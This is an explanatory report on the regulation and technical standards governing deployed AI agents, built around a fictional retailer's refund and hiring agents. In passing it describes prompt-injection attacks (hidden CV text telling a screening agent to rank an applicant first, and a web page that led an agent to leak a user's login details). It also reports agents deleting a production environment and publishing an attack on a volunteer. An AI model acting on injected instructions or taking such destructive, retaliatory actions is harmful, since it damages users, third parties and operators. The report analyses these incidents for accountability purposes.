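# Transparency and accountability of deployed AI agents: gaps in regulation and industry standards

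## What a deployed AI agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside itself. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applications and write software. Laws and technical standards on AI transparency and accountability cover agents too, but most were developed around systems that produce a text, a score or a recommendation for a person to review. An agent may send an email or transfer money before anyone reviews what it is doing.

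"AI agent" has no universally accepted definition, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL counted around ten competing definitions in a single survey, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. EU law does not define the term either. Some writers distinguish "agentic AI" from a single agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, for example, uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that split up a task and pursue it over long periods.

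### A fictional retailer

In this fictional example, a European retailer deploys a customer service agent. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, sends email and pays refunds of up to 200 euros. It handles 20,000 cases a month. The retailer rents the agent's platform from a software vendor, and the platform runs on a third company's language model. Later, the retailer's personnel department asks to use the same platform to rank job applicants.

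*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists nine common types of agent, including customer-service agents that fetch order histories and process refunds, and recruitment agents that rank candidates. Nannini and colleagues argue that most agents share the same basic design, so the rules that apply depend mainly on the field of work, the kind of action and whose rights it affects. The personnel department's request therefore changes the retailer's legal position a good deal, although the technology stays the same. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, software that ranks applicants is a high-risk system, which means that its use makes it subject to the Act's strictest product duties.

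### From answering to acting

If a customer wrote that a kettle had arrived broken, a plain chatbot would explain the refund policy, and a clerk would handle the complaint.

The language model inside an agent also produces only text. The difference is the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. When the model's output requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The first output might be a request for the order record, the next a request to refund 39 euros through the payment system, and the one after that an email to the customer. If the payment system returns an error, the scaffolding feeds that back too, and the next output may be a second attempt or a hand-over to a clerk. Nobody programmed this sequence in advance. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*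 (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, points out that this makes an advanced agent non-deterministic. Two customers with the same broken kettle may therefore get different treatment.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish agents by five traits, all present in the kettle case. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, executes intermediate steps without a person's approval for each one, changes the state of outside systems, and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, but tool use alone doesn't distinguish an agent from a chatbot, since many chatbots can look up a delivery date without changing anything. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, likewise counts a system that retrieves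 information as an agent only if the system uses that information in a loop of planning and acting.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products compiled from public documents, offers a practical threshold for what counts as an agent. It includes only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls without help, choose among tools, write to a computer as well as read from it, and work from a high-level instruction. It also requires generality, so it leaves out products built for a single field. The retailer's platform might well have qualified, but an agent that handles only refunds would not. These criteria are a sensible way to keep the catalogue short, but they are a poor guide to accountability because a narrow agent with access to the payment system still moves money.

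The amount of human approval varies, even within one product. Staufer and colleagues describe the person's role on a five-step scale: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. At the retailer, a clerk might be an approver for refunds above 200 euros and at most an observer for smaller ones. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but agents triggered by a change to a record can run in the background without approval.

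It is unclear how many deployed agents run unsupervised. The DRCF wrote in March 2026, without giving a count, that most current deployments need close supervision and handle only a few steps. Staufer and colleagues, looking at products on sale at the end of 2025, found that business agents often operate at the upper levels of the scale once deployed, triggered by events such as an incoming email. But they read documentation and did not test the products, so their finding concerns what the products allow. Whatever the number, agents carry a different kind of risk from chatbots, because an agent's mistake can do harm directly. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm when a person acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the mistake first.

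### Who can see and control what

The retailer's agent involves five parties. The model developer trains the general-purpose model. The agent provider, here the platform vendor, builds the agent or the platform for building it, and puts it on the market. The deployer is the retailer, which uses the agent in its own work. The users are the employees who instruct and supervise the agent. An affected third party is a person or organisation that is affected by the agent's action without having chosen to use the agent, such as the customer with the kettle or, later, a job applicant.

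The model developer controls the training and decides when to release or retire a version. It knows little about the retailer, and if it receives a refund case at all, it receives it as text like any other. The vendor controls the connections to other software, the permission settings and the form of the action log, a record of what the agent did, with which tool and data, and under whose authority. It can't foresee everything its customers will connect. The retailer sets the agent's purpose, its 200-euro limit and the databases it can reach. It sees the cases and their outcomes but can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe this split as typical of business platforms, where vendor and customer produce the agent jointly and neither fully controls or sees the other's part. The retailer's employees see whatever the platform shows them on screen.

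The customer who receives an email may not know that an agent wrote it, or that an agent turned down her refund. Interface treats this as a problem of "visibility", a term from the researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, because people who don't know they are dealing with an agent may be unable to hold its developer or deployer to account.

Some companies occupy several of these positions. OpenAI makes the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs, but it has limited control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses. HubSpot controls the scaffolding of its agents, but OpenAI supplies the models and customers configure the agents. Nearly all of the 30 products in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so an outage or a drop in safety at one developer could affect many deployers who had no part in causing it.

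The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a deployer as whoever has "authority" over a system, which means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. Under EU law, a deployer doesn't need to understand the model or have technical control over it. An employee who follows the company's instructions is not a separate deployer, and a company that orders an advertisement from an agency, with no say over whether or how the agency uses AI, isn't a deployer. The retailer is clearly a deployer. It could also become a provider, since the Commission counts as a provider any organisation that develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service under its own name. It is harder to say when configuring a rented platform amounts to developing a system.

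The length of the chain also makes fault hard to prove. So many companies contribute to an agent that an injured person may struggle to show that any one of them caused the harm, which Interface calls the "many hands" problem. According to Interface, deployers often end up with the legal burden anyway because they had less bargaining power over their contracts.

### Transparency and accountability

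Transparency depends on who receives what information, and when. The customer should learn by the start of the exchange that she is dealing with an AI system. The retailer needs to know what the agent can do before it signs the vendor's contract. A regulator may want the action log months later, when a complaint comes in. Meeting one of these needs doesn't meet the others, so calling an agent "transparent" means little without naming the recipient. The duties explained in the European Commission's guidelines have a fairly narrow purpose, which is to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud by letting people recognise AI when they meet it. This lets the customer know that an AI system answered her, but not why it refused the refund.

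Accountability means that someone identifiable must explain an action, correct it and answer for it. The retailer can correct a wrongly refused refund in a minute. Explaining the refusal is harder, because part of the reason may lie in the vendor's scaffolding or the developer's model. The DRCF gives nearly the same example, in which a lack of transparency may make it difficult for customers to contest an agent's refusal of a refund and may put the company in breach of consumer, contract or data protection law.

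UK regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. They have since set out how existing law applies to personal agents in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Staufer and colleagues warn of an architecture in which no single entity bears clear responsibility. Both positions can be right, because the law can hold a retailer responsible to its customer even when the retailer lacks the information to explain what happened or prevent it from happening again.

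### Laws, guidance, standards, certificates and protocols

People in the field use "rules" and "standards" for several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and whether anyone has to follow them.

| Kind | Who writes or issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A legislature | Yes, and courts decide what it means | The EU AI Act |
| Regulator's guidance | A public authority with a role in applying the law | No, but it shows how that authority reads the law | The Commission's guidelines on transparency |
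| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | Not by itself, though a law or contract can give it force | The draft European standards for high-risk systems |
| Certificate | An auditor, after checking an organisation or product against a standard | No, it is evidence about its holder | A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Agent protocol | Technology companies and open-source projects | No, but software that ignores it can't connect | The Model Context Protocol (MCP) |

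The transparency duties in the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July, but the covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, and the guidelines apply only from adoption. Even then, they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a retailer that follows the guidelines in full could still lose a case.

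A harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard, comes closer to law. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, those who follow it can claim a presumption that they comply with the legal requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues report that the harmonised standards for the AI Act were still drafts in early 2026.

It is easy to read too much into certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so an auditor certifies how an organisation runs its AI processes and does not test a particular product. A retailer can learn something from a vendor's certificate about how the vendor manages its AI work, but gets no direct evidence of whether the agent refunds the right person.

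An agent protocol is a shared technical format that agents use to reach tools or other agents. 20 of the 30 products in the index support MCP, a protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP specifies how an agent requests an action from a tool, but it doesn't cover whether the agent should make that request.

### Three kinds of gap

Critics who say that the rules for agents have gaps may mean that no rule exists, that a rule exists but does not specify how to comply, or that a rule is clear but nobody can yet carry it out. Each gap needs a different remedy, and a new law would do little to fix the third.

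A rule is missing for agents that visit other people's websites. Sites usually refuse automated visitors through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should leave alone. It was designed for crawlers, and Staufer and colleagues observe that site owners have no mechanism for negotiating or checking terms with an agent that acts for a customer. It is less clear whether a rule is missing for liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps remaining, especially for model developers. Yet negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and Interface says the problem is that this test has not been clearly adapted to agents. If that is the only problem, the rule exists but lacks detail.

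Underspecified rules are probably the retailer's most common problem. For example, the UK data protection regulator expects "meaningful human involvement", according to the DRCF's summary. If this applied to all 20,000 of the retailer's monthly cases, and a clerk spent three minutes on each, the checking would take 1,000 hours a month, roughly the work of six full-time employees. The phrase alone doesn't settle whether the retailer could check only a sample, or only refunds above 50 euros. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules apply to agents but describes the Commission's own thinking on them as "only preliminary".

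The clearest example of a rule that may be impossible to meet concerns drift, a change in a deployed agent's behaviour that nobody decided on. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace its drift. They base this on the text of the Act and on draft standards. They did not test any product, and a court might read the Act more leniently. The conclusion does not apply to the refund agent, because handling refunds doesn't make it a high-risk system. It does apply to the personnel department's planned ranking agent if that agent's behaviour drifts and the provider cannot trace how. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so engineers have some time to find a way to trace drift.

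## Working out which rules apply to an agent

An agent's legal duties depend mostly on what it does, so an organisation has to establish that first. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first compliance task, before any study of the agent's architecture, is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data that pass through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The retailer needs the inventory too, because only the retailer knows everything it has connected to the vendor's platform.

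The list for the refund agent is short, but almost every entry leads to a law. The agent handles names, addresses and order histories, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies. Its link to the payment system may make it subject to EU payment services law, and its messages to customers fall under the AI Act's transparency rules. Nannini and colleagues observe that most types of agent handle personal data, so a company usually has to comply with the GDPR whatever the agent's status under the AI Act.

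The proposal also includes a use for the inventory after launch. A company would sort the entries into four levels: field of work, business process, type of decision and single action. For example, a 39-euro refund for a kettle would inherit the legal rules and risk rating that the retailer had set for small refunds. The software would combine these with live information, such as the model's confidence, to determine whether a clerk should review the case.

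Reliable figures on how many organisations keep such an inventory are hard to find. Staufer and colleagues' index covers the products that vendors sell, so it has little information about what buyers have connected them to.

### Classifying an agent under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so a company classifies its agent like any other AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The refund agent easily meets this definition. When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer has duties for the model, and separate duties apply to the agent.

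Next, the company checks whether Article 5 prohibits the use. The European Commission considers the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. A refund agent that steered confused elderly customers away from valid claims might breach them if the harm were significant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026), a book comparing AI rules in several jurisdictions, also lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the prohibited practices. The personnel department should therefore be wary of any feature that scores applicants' facial expressions. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

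If the use is legal, the company checks whether it makes the agent a high-risk system. Under Article 6(1), an agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data would usually qualify as a medical device and be high-risk under this rule. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

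The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants (Annex III, point 4(a)) but not refunding a customer for a broken kettle. Nannini and colleagues add that the provider's description of the technology does not affect whether a use is on the list.

| | Refund agent | Applicant-ranking agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Looks up orders, sends email, pays refunds | Reads CVs, ranks applicants, drafts replies |
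| Affected people | Customers | Job applicants |
| High-risk system? | No | Yes, under Annex III |
| Main AI Act duties | Disclosure under Article 50 | All high-risk duties, plus disclosure if it converses with applicants |
| Data protection | GDPR | GDPR, with particular attention to its limits on automated decisions |

Under the high-risk duties in the right-hand column, the provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and has to assess whether the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer has separate duties. None of these duties apply to the refund agent, even if both agents run on the same platform and model.

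Adding one feature could change the refund agent's classification. If the retailer let the agent decide whether a customer may pay in instalments, it would be assessing creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. An inventory made at launch and never updated would not show the change.

Article 6(3) exempts systems from high-risk classification if they fall within an Annex III area but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document its assessment that the system qualifies before putting it on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The personnel department's agent is unlikely to qualify, because its rankings directly affect who gets an interview.

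Companies may look for other ways to avoid the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would block at least two. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft, since a recruiter who reviews the ranking doesn't change what the software is for. Enzai, a vendor of AI governance software, reports that the draft counts several agents working together towards a high-risk decision as one high-risk system. The retailer could not avoid the classification by having one agent summarise CVs and another score the summaries.

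The Commission consulted on the draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's approach and expects national authorities to follow them.

An agent that talks to people or generates content must also meet the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, whatever its risk class. For the refund agent, these duties are the main thing the Act adds to the laws that already applied to the retailer.

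### Platforms that can't foresee their uses

Classification depends on the intended purpose, and a general-purpose platform may have hundreds of purposes. The retailer, not its vendor, decided to use the platform for refunds and then for hiring.

Nannini and colleagues see two options for such a vendor. It can exclude high-risk uses through both contracts and technical restrictions, or it can build the whole platform to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use requires. The first option loses customers, and the second makes every customer pay for safeguards that most don't need. A vendor that does neither risks acquiring the duties of a high-risk provider, or at least a duty to assist one, because of how a customer uses the platform.

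A line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is unlikely to be enough. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, concludes from the draft guidelines that such a disclaimer fails if the product's positioning invites those uses. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the guidelines as requiring providers to describe the intended purpose consistently across all their materials, including the various uses of a multi-purpose system. A contract clause against use in hiring won't help much if the vendor's website promotes the product for faster hiring. The retailer is also at risk, because a deployer that uses a general platform for an Annex III purpose can legally become the provider.

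Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of definitions of agentic AI, that "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can't work for agents, because an agent generates its steps as it goes and the developer can't foresee them. But the classification rules depend mainly on an agent's uses, which a vendor can foresee far better than its individual steps. For example, a vendor can predict that some customers will connect a business platform to their recruitment software, even if it can't predict whether the agent will query the order database before or after the payment system. The objection is stronger against the duty to assess risks, where the order of the steps may matter a great deal.

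### What applies now and what waits until 2027 and 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and changed its timetable days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The resulting dates are as follows.

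| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the duty to support staff's AI literacy | Covers both agents |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | Indirect, through the model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including Article 50 | The refund agent's disclosure duties |
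| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August | The vendor may have to mark what the platform generates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | The applicant-ranking agent |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None |

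Analyses from before July can mislead readers about when the requirements for high-risk systems apply. In April, Nannini and colleagues described these requirements as "already binding" for systems that reach the market after the applicable dates. That qualification is easy to overlook, and the date for recruitment software has since been postponed by sixteen months. The requirements are part of the adopted law, but no provider of an applicant-ranking agent has to meet them before December 2027.

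Some agents may escape the high-risk requirements for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the European Union exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the requirements start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one unit on the market is enough to exempt other units of the same type and model. If the vendor lawfully sells a single copy of its ranking agent in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

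This exemption suits agents badly. Vendors keep changing their products, and model developers retire old versions. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, few agents will keep the exemption for long. If it doesn't, an agent could still be exempt in 2029 even though it behaves little like the product sold in 2027.

The legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish a first harmonised standard until October 2026.

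Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical. She considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and the Omnibus a largely cosmetic change that gave Brussels more time. Her description of the Omnibus is fair as to the substance of the high-risk requirements, which survive largely intact. But the delay matters for job applicants, because an applicant whom an agent ranks last in early 2027 can rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law but not on the AI Act's high-risk safeguards.

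Since February 2025, providers and deployers of any AI system have had to attend to the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. The Omnibus softened this duty, so a company must now take measures to support its staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The retailer should therefore train the clerks who handle the refund agent's difficult cases, even though the agent is not a high-risk system.

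The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that testing bodies use when they apply for official designation. It appears there under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". The entry does not define the term and creates no duties for providers or deployers. It may not cover the retailer's platform, because the same list has a separate code for systems based on general-purpose models.

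### Whether the Act fits agents

In the Commission's view, the Act applies to agents because its existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, accept in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies in principle. But they argue that it falls short in practice on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

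The Commission is right that agents aren't exempt from the Act just because its definitions never use the word "agent". But a provider can know that the Act covers its agent and still not know how to comply. The retailer's two agents are a useful test of where the Act's requirements fail.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a standard by which an output is correct or incorrect. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The ranking agent has the same problem, since no single order of applicants is correct. Ordinary ranking software that takes no actions has it too, so the difficulty lies more with judgement tasks than with agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati's point about robustness is more specific to agents. They write that the Act concentrates on technical redundancy and may miss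 an agent whose objectives gradually shift over weeks of use.

Gardhouse and Oueslati's argument that the Act leaves a gap on misuse depends partly on interpretation. The Act names familiar attacks that high-risk systems must be protected against, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. It doesn't name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, an applicant could add white text on a white page telling a screening agent to rank her first. A court might treat prompt injection as an adversarial example, in which case the gap would be small. Gardhouse and Oueslati also point out that only model developers have a duty to address wider misuse, such as criminals using an agent for cyberattacks.

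The privacy argument is that the AI Act's data rules were written for a finite dataset that a provider can check before release, whereas an agent keeps collecting information as it works. If the ranking agent looked up applicants online, the provider could not have checked those pages in advance. The GDPR would still give the applicants some protection, but the provider would find little guidance in the Act on how to manage the data well.

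One of their points about equity is easy to confirm. The Act requires public bodies and certain private companies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This duty generally doesn't cover private employers, so the retailer could start ranking applicants without an assessment. Legislators made that choice for all recruitment software, but agents make it more consequential.

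Their argument is strongest on oversight. Article 14 requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, which helps if stopping it prevents the harm. If the ranking agent has emailed 300 rejections in a minute, stopping it does not help those 300 people. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that an agent stopped partway through a task may have no safe state to return to. The Act also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks and level of autonomy. A regulator could interpret this as requiring approval before an irreversible step, but providers cannot yet rely on that interpretation.

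The paper recommends guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and technical standards that deal explicitly with agents. Neither would require amending the Act. If the paper is right, the main gap is missing detail, and legislators could leave the Act's text mostly unchanged.

### Comparing definitions and regimes

Osmond and Jego compared how eleven documents describe agentic AI, including the EU AI Act, the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales. They checked these descriptions against a definition they wrote using the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They found that all eleven documents describe the technology inaccurately, with four recurring errors.

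Some documents wrongly attribute human faculties such as judgement to software. Some use definitions that are too narrow and cover only systems of several cooperating agents. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas Osmond and Jego say the important change is a structural one, the addition of scaffolding that runs the model in a loop. Still others mistakenly describe agents as learning from experience when the model's weights are fixed and the software only retrieves stored text.

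The error about cooperating agents has the clearest practical consequences. A law that adopted that definition would not cover the retailer's single refund agent, even though the agent has access to the payment system. Osmond and Jego conclude that regulators should look at tool permissions, system prompts and access controls, which is close to what the inventory records.

Their evidence is weaker than one would expect from eleven documents. One is a bank's press release and another is an academic working paper, and neither is binding. Several others, including the AI Act, don't define agentic AI, so the comparison uses a general definition of AI instead. The yardstick comes from companies that sell agents, and it also describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning", the sort of language criticised elsewhere in the comparison. Under the AI Act, a poor definition of agents causes limited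 problems, because the duties depend on how a system is used.

Darapaneni and colleagues divided an AI system into eight layers: source data, retrieval, model, output, memory, agent, action and feedback. They scored six regimes on how well they cover each layer, from 0 (no provision applies) to 3 (a specific and enforceable duty applies). The scores averaged 1.9 for the first four layers and 1.0 for the last four. The agent layer, which concerns delegated authority, averaged 0.3. The EU AI Act scored 3 on source data and model, 1 on action and 0 on agent.

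Darapaneni and colleagues call a system "compliant yet ungoverned" at a layer if it meets every applicable rule, no rule imposes a duty specific to that layer, and the rules would neither prevent nor record some harm that could begin there. Their example is a fictional chest X-ray system in an Indian clinic that orders a follow-up test without a doctor's involvement. It might order the test even though the patient's notes show she declined further testing.

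The scores are the writers' interpretation of the legal texts, as they acknowledge, and are based on this one medical case. Other lawyers might score differently. Averaging also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which is doubtful. More seriously, the scale gives higher scores to rules written for a particular layer. A general duty of care that applies to everything an agent does can score at most 2, and the EU score covers only the AI Act, not consumer law or the GDPR. Only two of the six regimes scored above zero on the agent layer, and they are the two voluntary ones, NIST's framework and the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The matrix is therefore decent evidence that legislators have not written rules specifically about delegating authority to agents, but it is poor evidence that agents operate outside the law.

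### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

If the retailer opened shops abroad, it would have to work out again which rules apply. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but existing federal statutes still apply, including those that ban employment discrimination and those that give the Federal Trade Commission authority over unfair business practices. States and cities add their own rules, especially on hiring. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Illinois regulates the use of AI in video interviews.

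State law can change quickly. In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI systems that make consequential decisions. The state postponed the law's start, a court blocked the law in April 2026, and the state replaced it in May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the disclosure duties but drops impact assessments and the duties on algorithmic discrimination. A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These state rules would have little effect on the refund agent because they focus on hiring and other weighty decisions.

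UK regulators apply existing law to agents, as the DRCF's papers explain, so the laws that apply to the retailer would mainly be consumer, contract and data protection law. Osmond and Jego report that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, acknowledges that agentic AI has no formal legal definition. The regulator has warned about agents that have overly broad purposes or access to more personal data than they need. A refund agent that could read the whole customer database would clearly have more access than it needs.

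China has issued successive binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Of the four legal regimes in Darapaneni and colleagues' matrix, only China's gets the full score of 3 for output. The rules mostly bind companies that provide a service to the public, so a retailer with a customer-facing agent would probably have to consider the labelling duties. China's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, names agents as a source of risk, but according to Darapaneni and colleagues, no binding rules on agents had followed by October 2026.

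### Harm from agents that are not high-risk

Gardhouse and Oueslati describe three incidents with agents doing ordinary work. In December 2025, by their account, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. In the third incident, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that visited the page for its user sent the user's login details to an outside server.

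Writing code and browsing the web are not in themselves Annex III uses, so the high-risk duties would probably not have covered any of these agents even if they had been in force. Other rules might have applied in part. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data, which is relevant to the stolen login details, and developers of the most capable models have to manage certain risks at the model level. But the AI Act doesn't require the provider of an ordinary agent to test before release whether the agent deletes things it shouldn't, or to limit what the agent can delete.

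This feature of the Act is deliberate and can reasonably be defended. Most AI systems do little harm, and full high-risk duties for every scheduling assistant would be expensive. A company that bears the losses also has its own reasons to be careful, even without a law. The refund agent, for example, would cost the retailer 4 million euros a month if it paid the maximum in every case.

The defence is weaker when somebody else bears the loss. The volunteer in the OpenClaw incident had not chosen to use an agent. A customer wrongly denied a 39-euro refund may not find it worth complaining, and the retailer saves money whenever she doesn't. Consumer law gives her a claim once the agent has refused, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check before launch how often the agent rejects valid refund requests.

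## Choosing a standard and knowing what it proves

AI laws usually describe a result and leave the method open. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't tell a company how to measure it. Technical standards should supply the method. The Act doesn't require proof of accuracy for the refund agent, so the retailer depends on whatever voluntary certificates its vendor can show. Whether the document is mandatory or voluntary, the retailer needs to find out what somebody checked before issuing it.

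### The presumption of conformity

A vendor that puts an applicant-ranking agent on the market after the high-risk duties start will have to show that it meets them. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that a vendor which devises its own method has to defend it point by point. Following a harmonised standard is easier, because once the Official Journal has cited the standard, the vendor benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. But following the standard would not protect the vendor if an authority showed that the agent marked down every applicant over 50.

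Each harmonised standard has a Z annex, a table that matches its clauses with provisions of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the provisions listed in that table. In the clauses, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor can ignore every "should" and still claim the presumption.

The Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outside inspector has usually not examined the product. A buyer may assume that one has if the product has the presumption of conformity.

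### The European standards in December 2026

The Commission's request for standards, M/613, covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. They missed their 2025 deadlines, and by early December 2026 only one standard in the set appears to have reached the Official Journal. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft.

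| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment from May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 |
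| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft in early 2026 |

The delays are long. The logging draft was due to go out for comment in February 2025, according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), so it was more than fifteen months late. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late, going by CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The risk management text, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May, and the German standards body DIN (2026) was still collecting comments on it in November.

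CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and the Commission decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The UK standards body BSI said in a 23 July press release, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), that the standard carried a presumption of conformity, but the citation did not create one until almost three months later. Buyers should check the Official Journal to see whether a standard has legal effect.

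EN 18286 changes rather little for the retailer, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." The standard covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A vendor could follow it in full, and the personnel department would still have no common European test of whether the ranking agent disadvantages women or obeys instructions hidden in a CV. The drafts on bias and cybersecurity cover those subjects.

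Lawyers may also argue about which requirements this first presumption covers. The European Commission's standardisation request describes it as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but CEN and CENELEC present EN 18286 mainly as a way to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on delayed standards if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, ends positively. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. According to Nannini and colleagues, it applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of the end of 2026. The committee will deal with comments from the enquiry on these drafts only in the next version. If a consumer group points out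 during the enquiry that a test misses something important, the first version may still be used to judge compliance with the law before the test is fixed.

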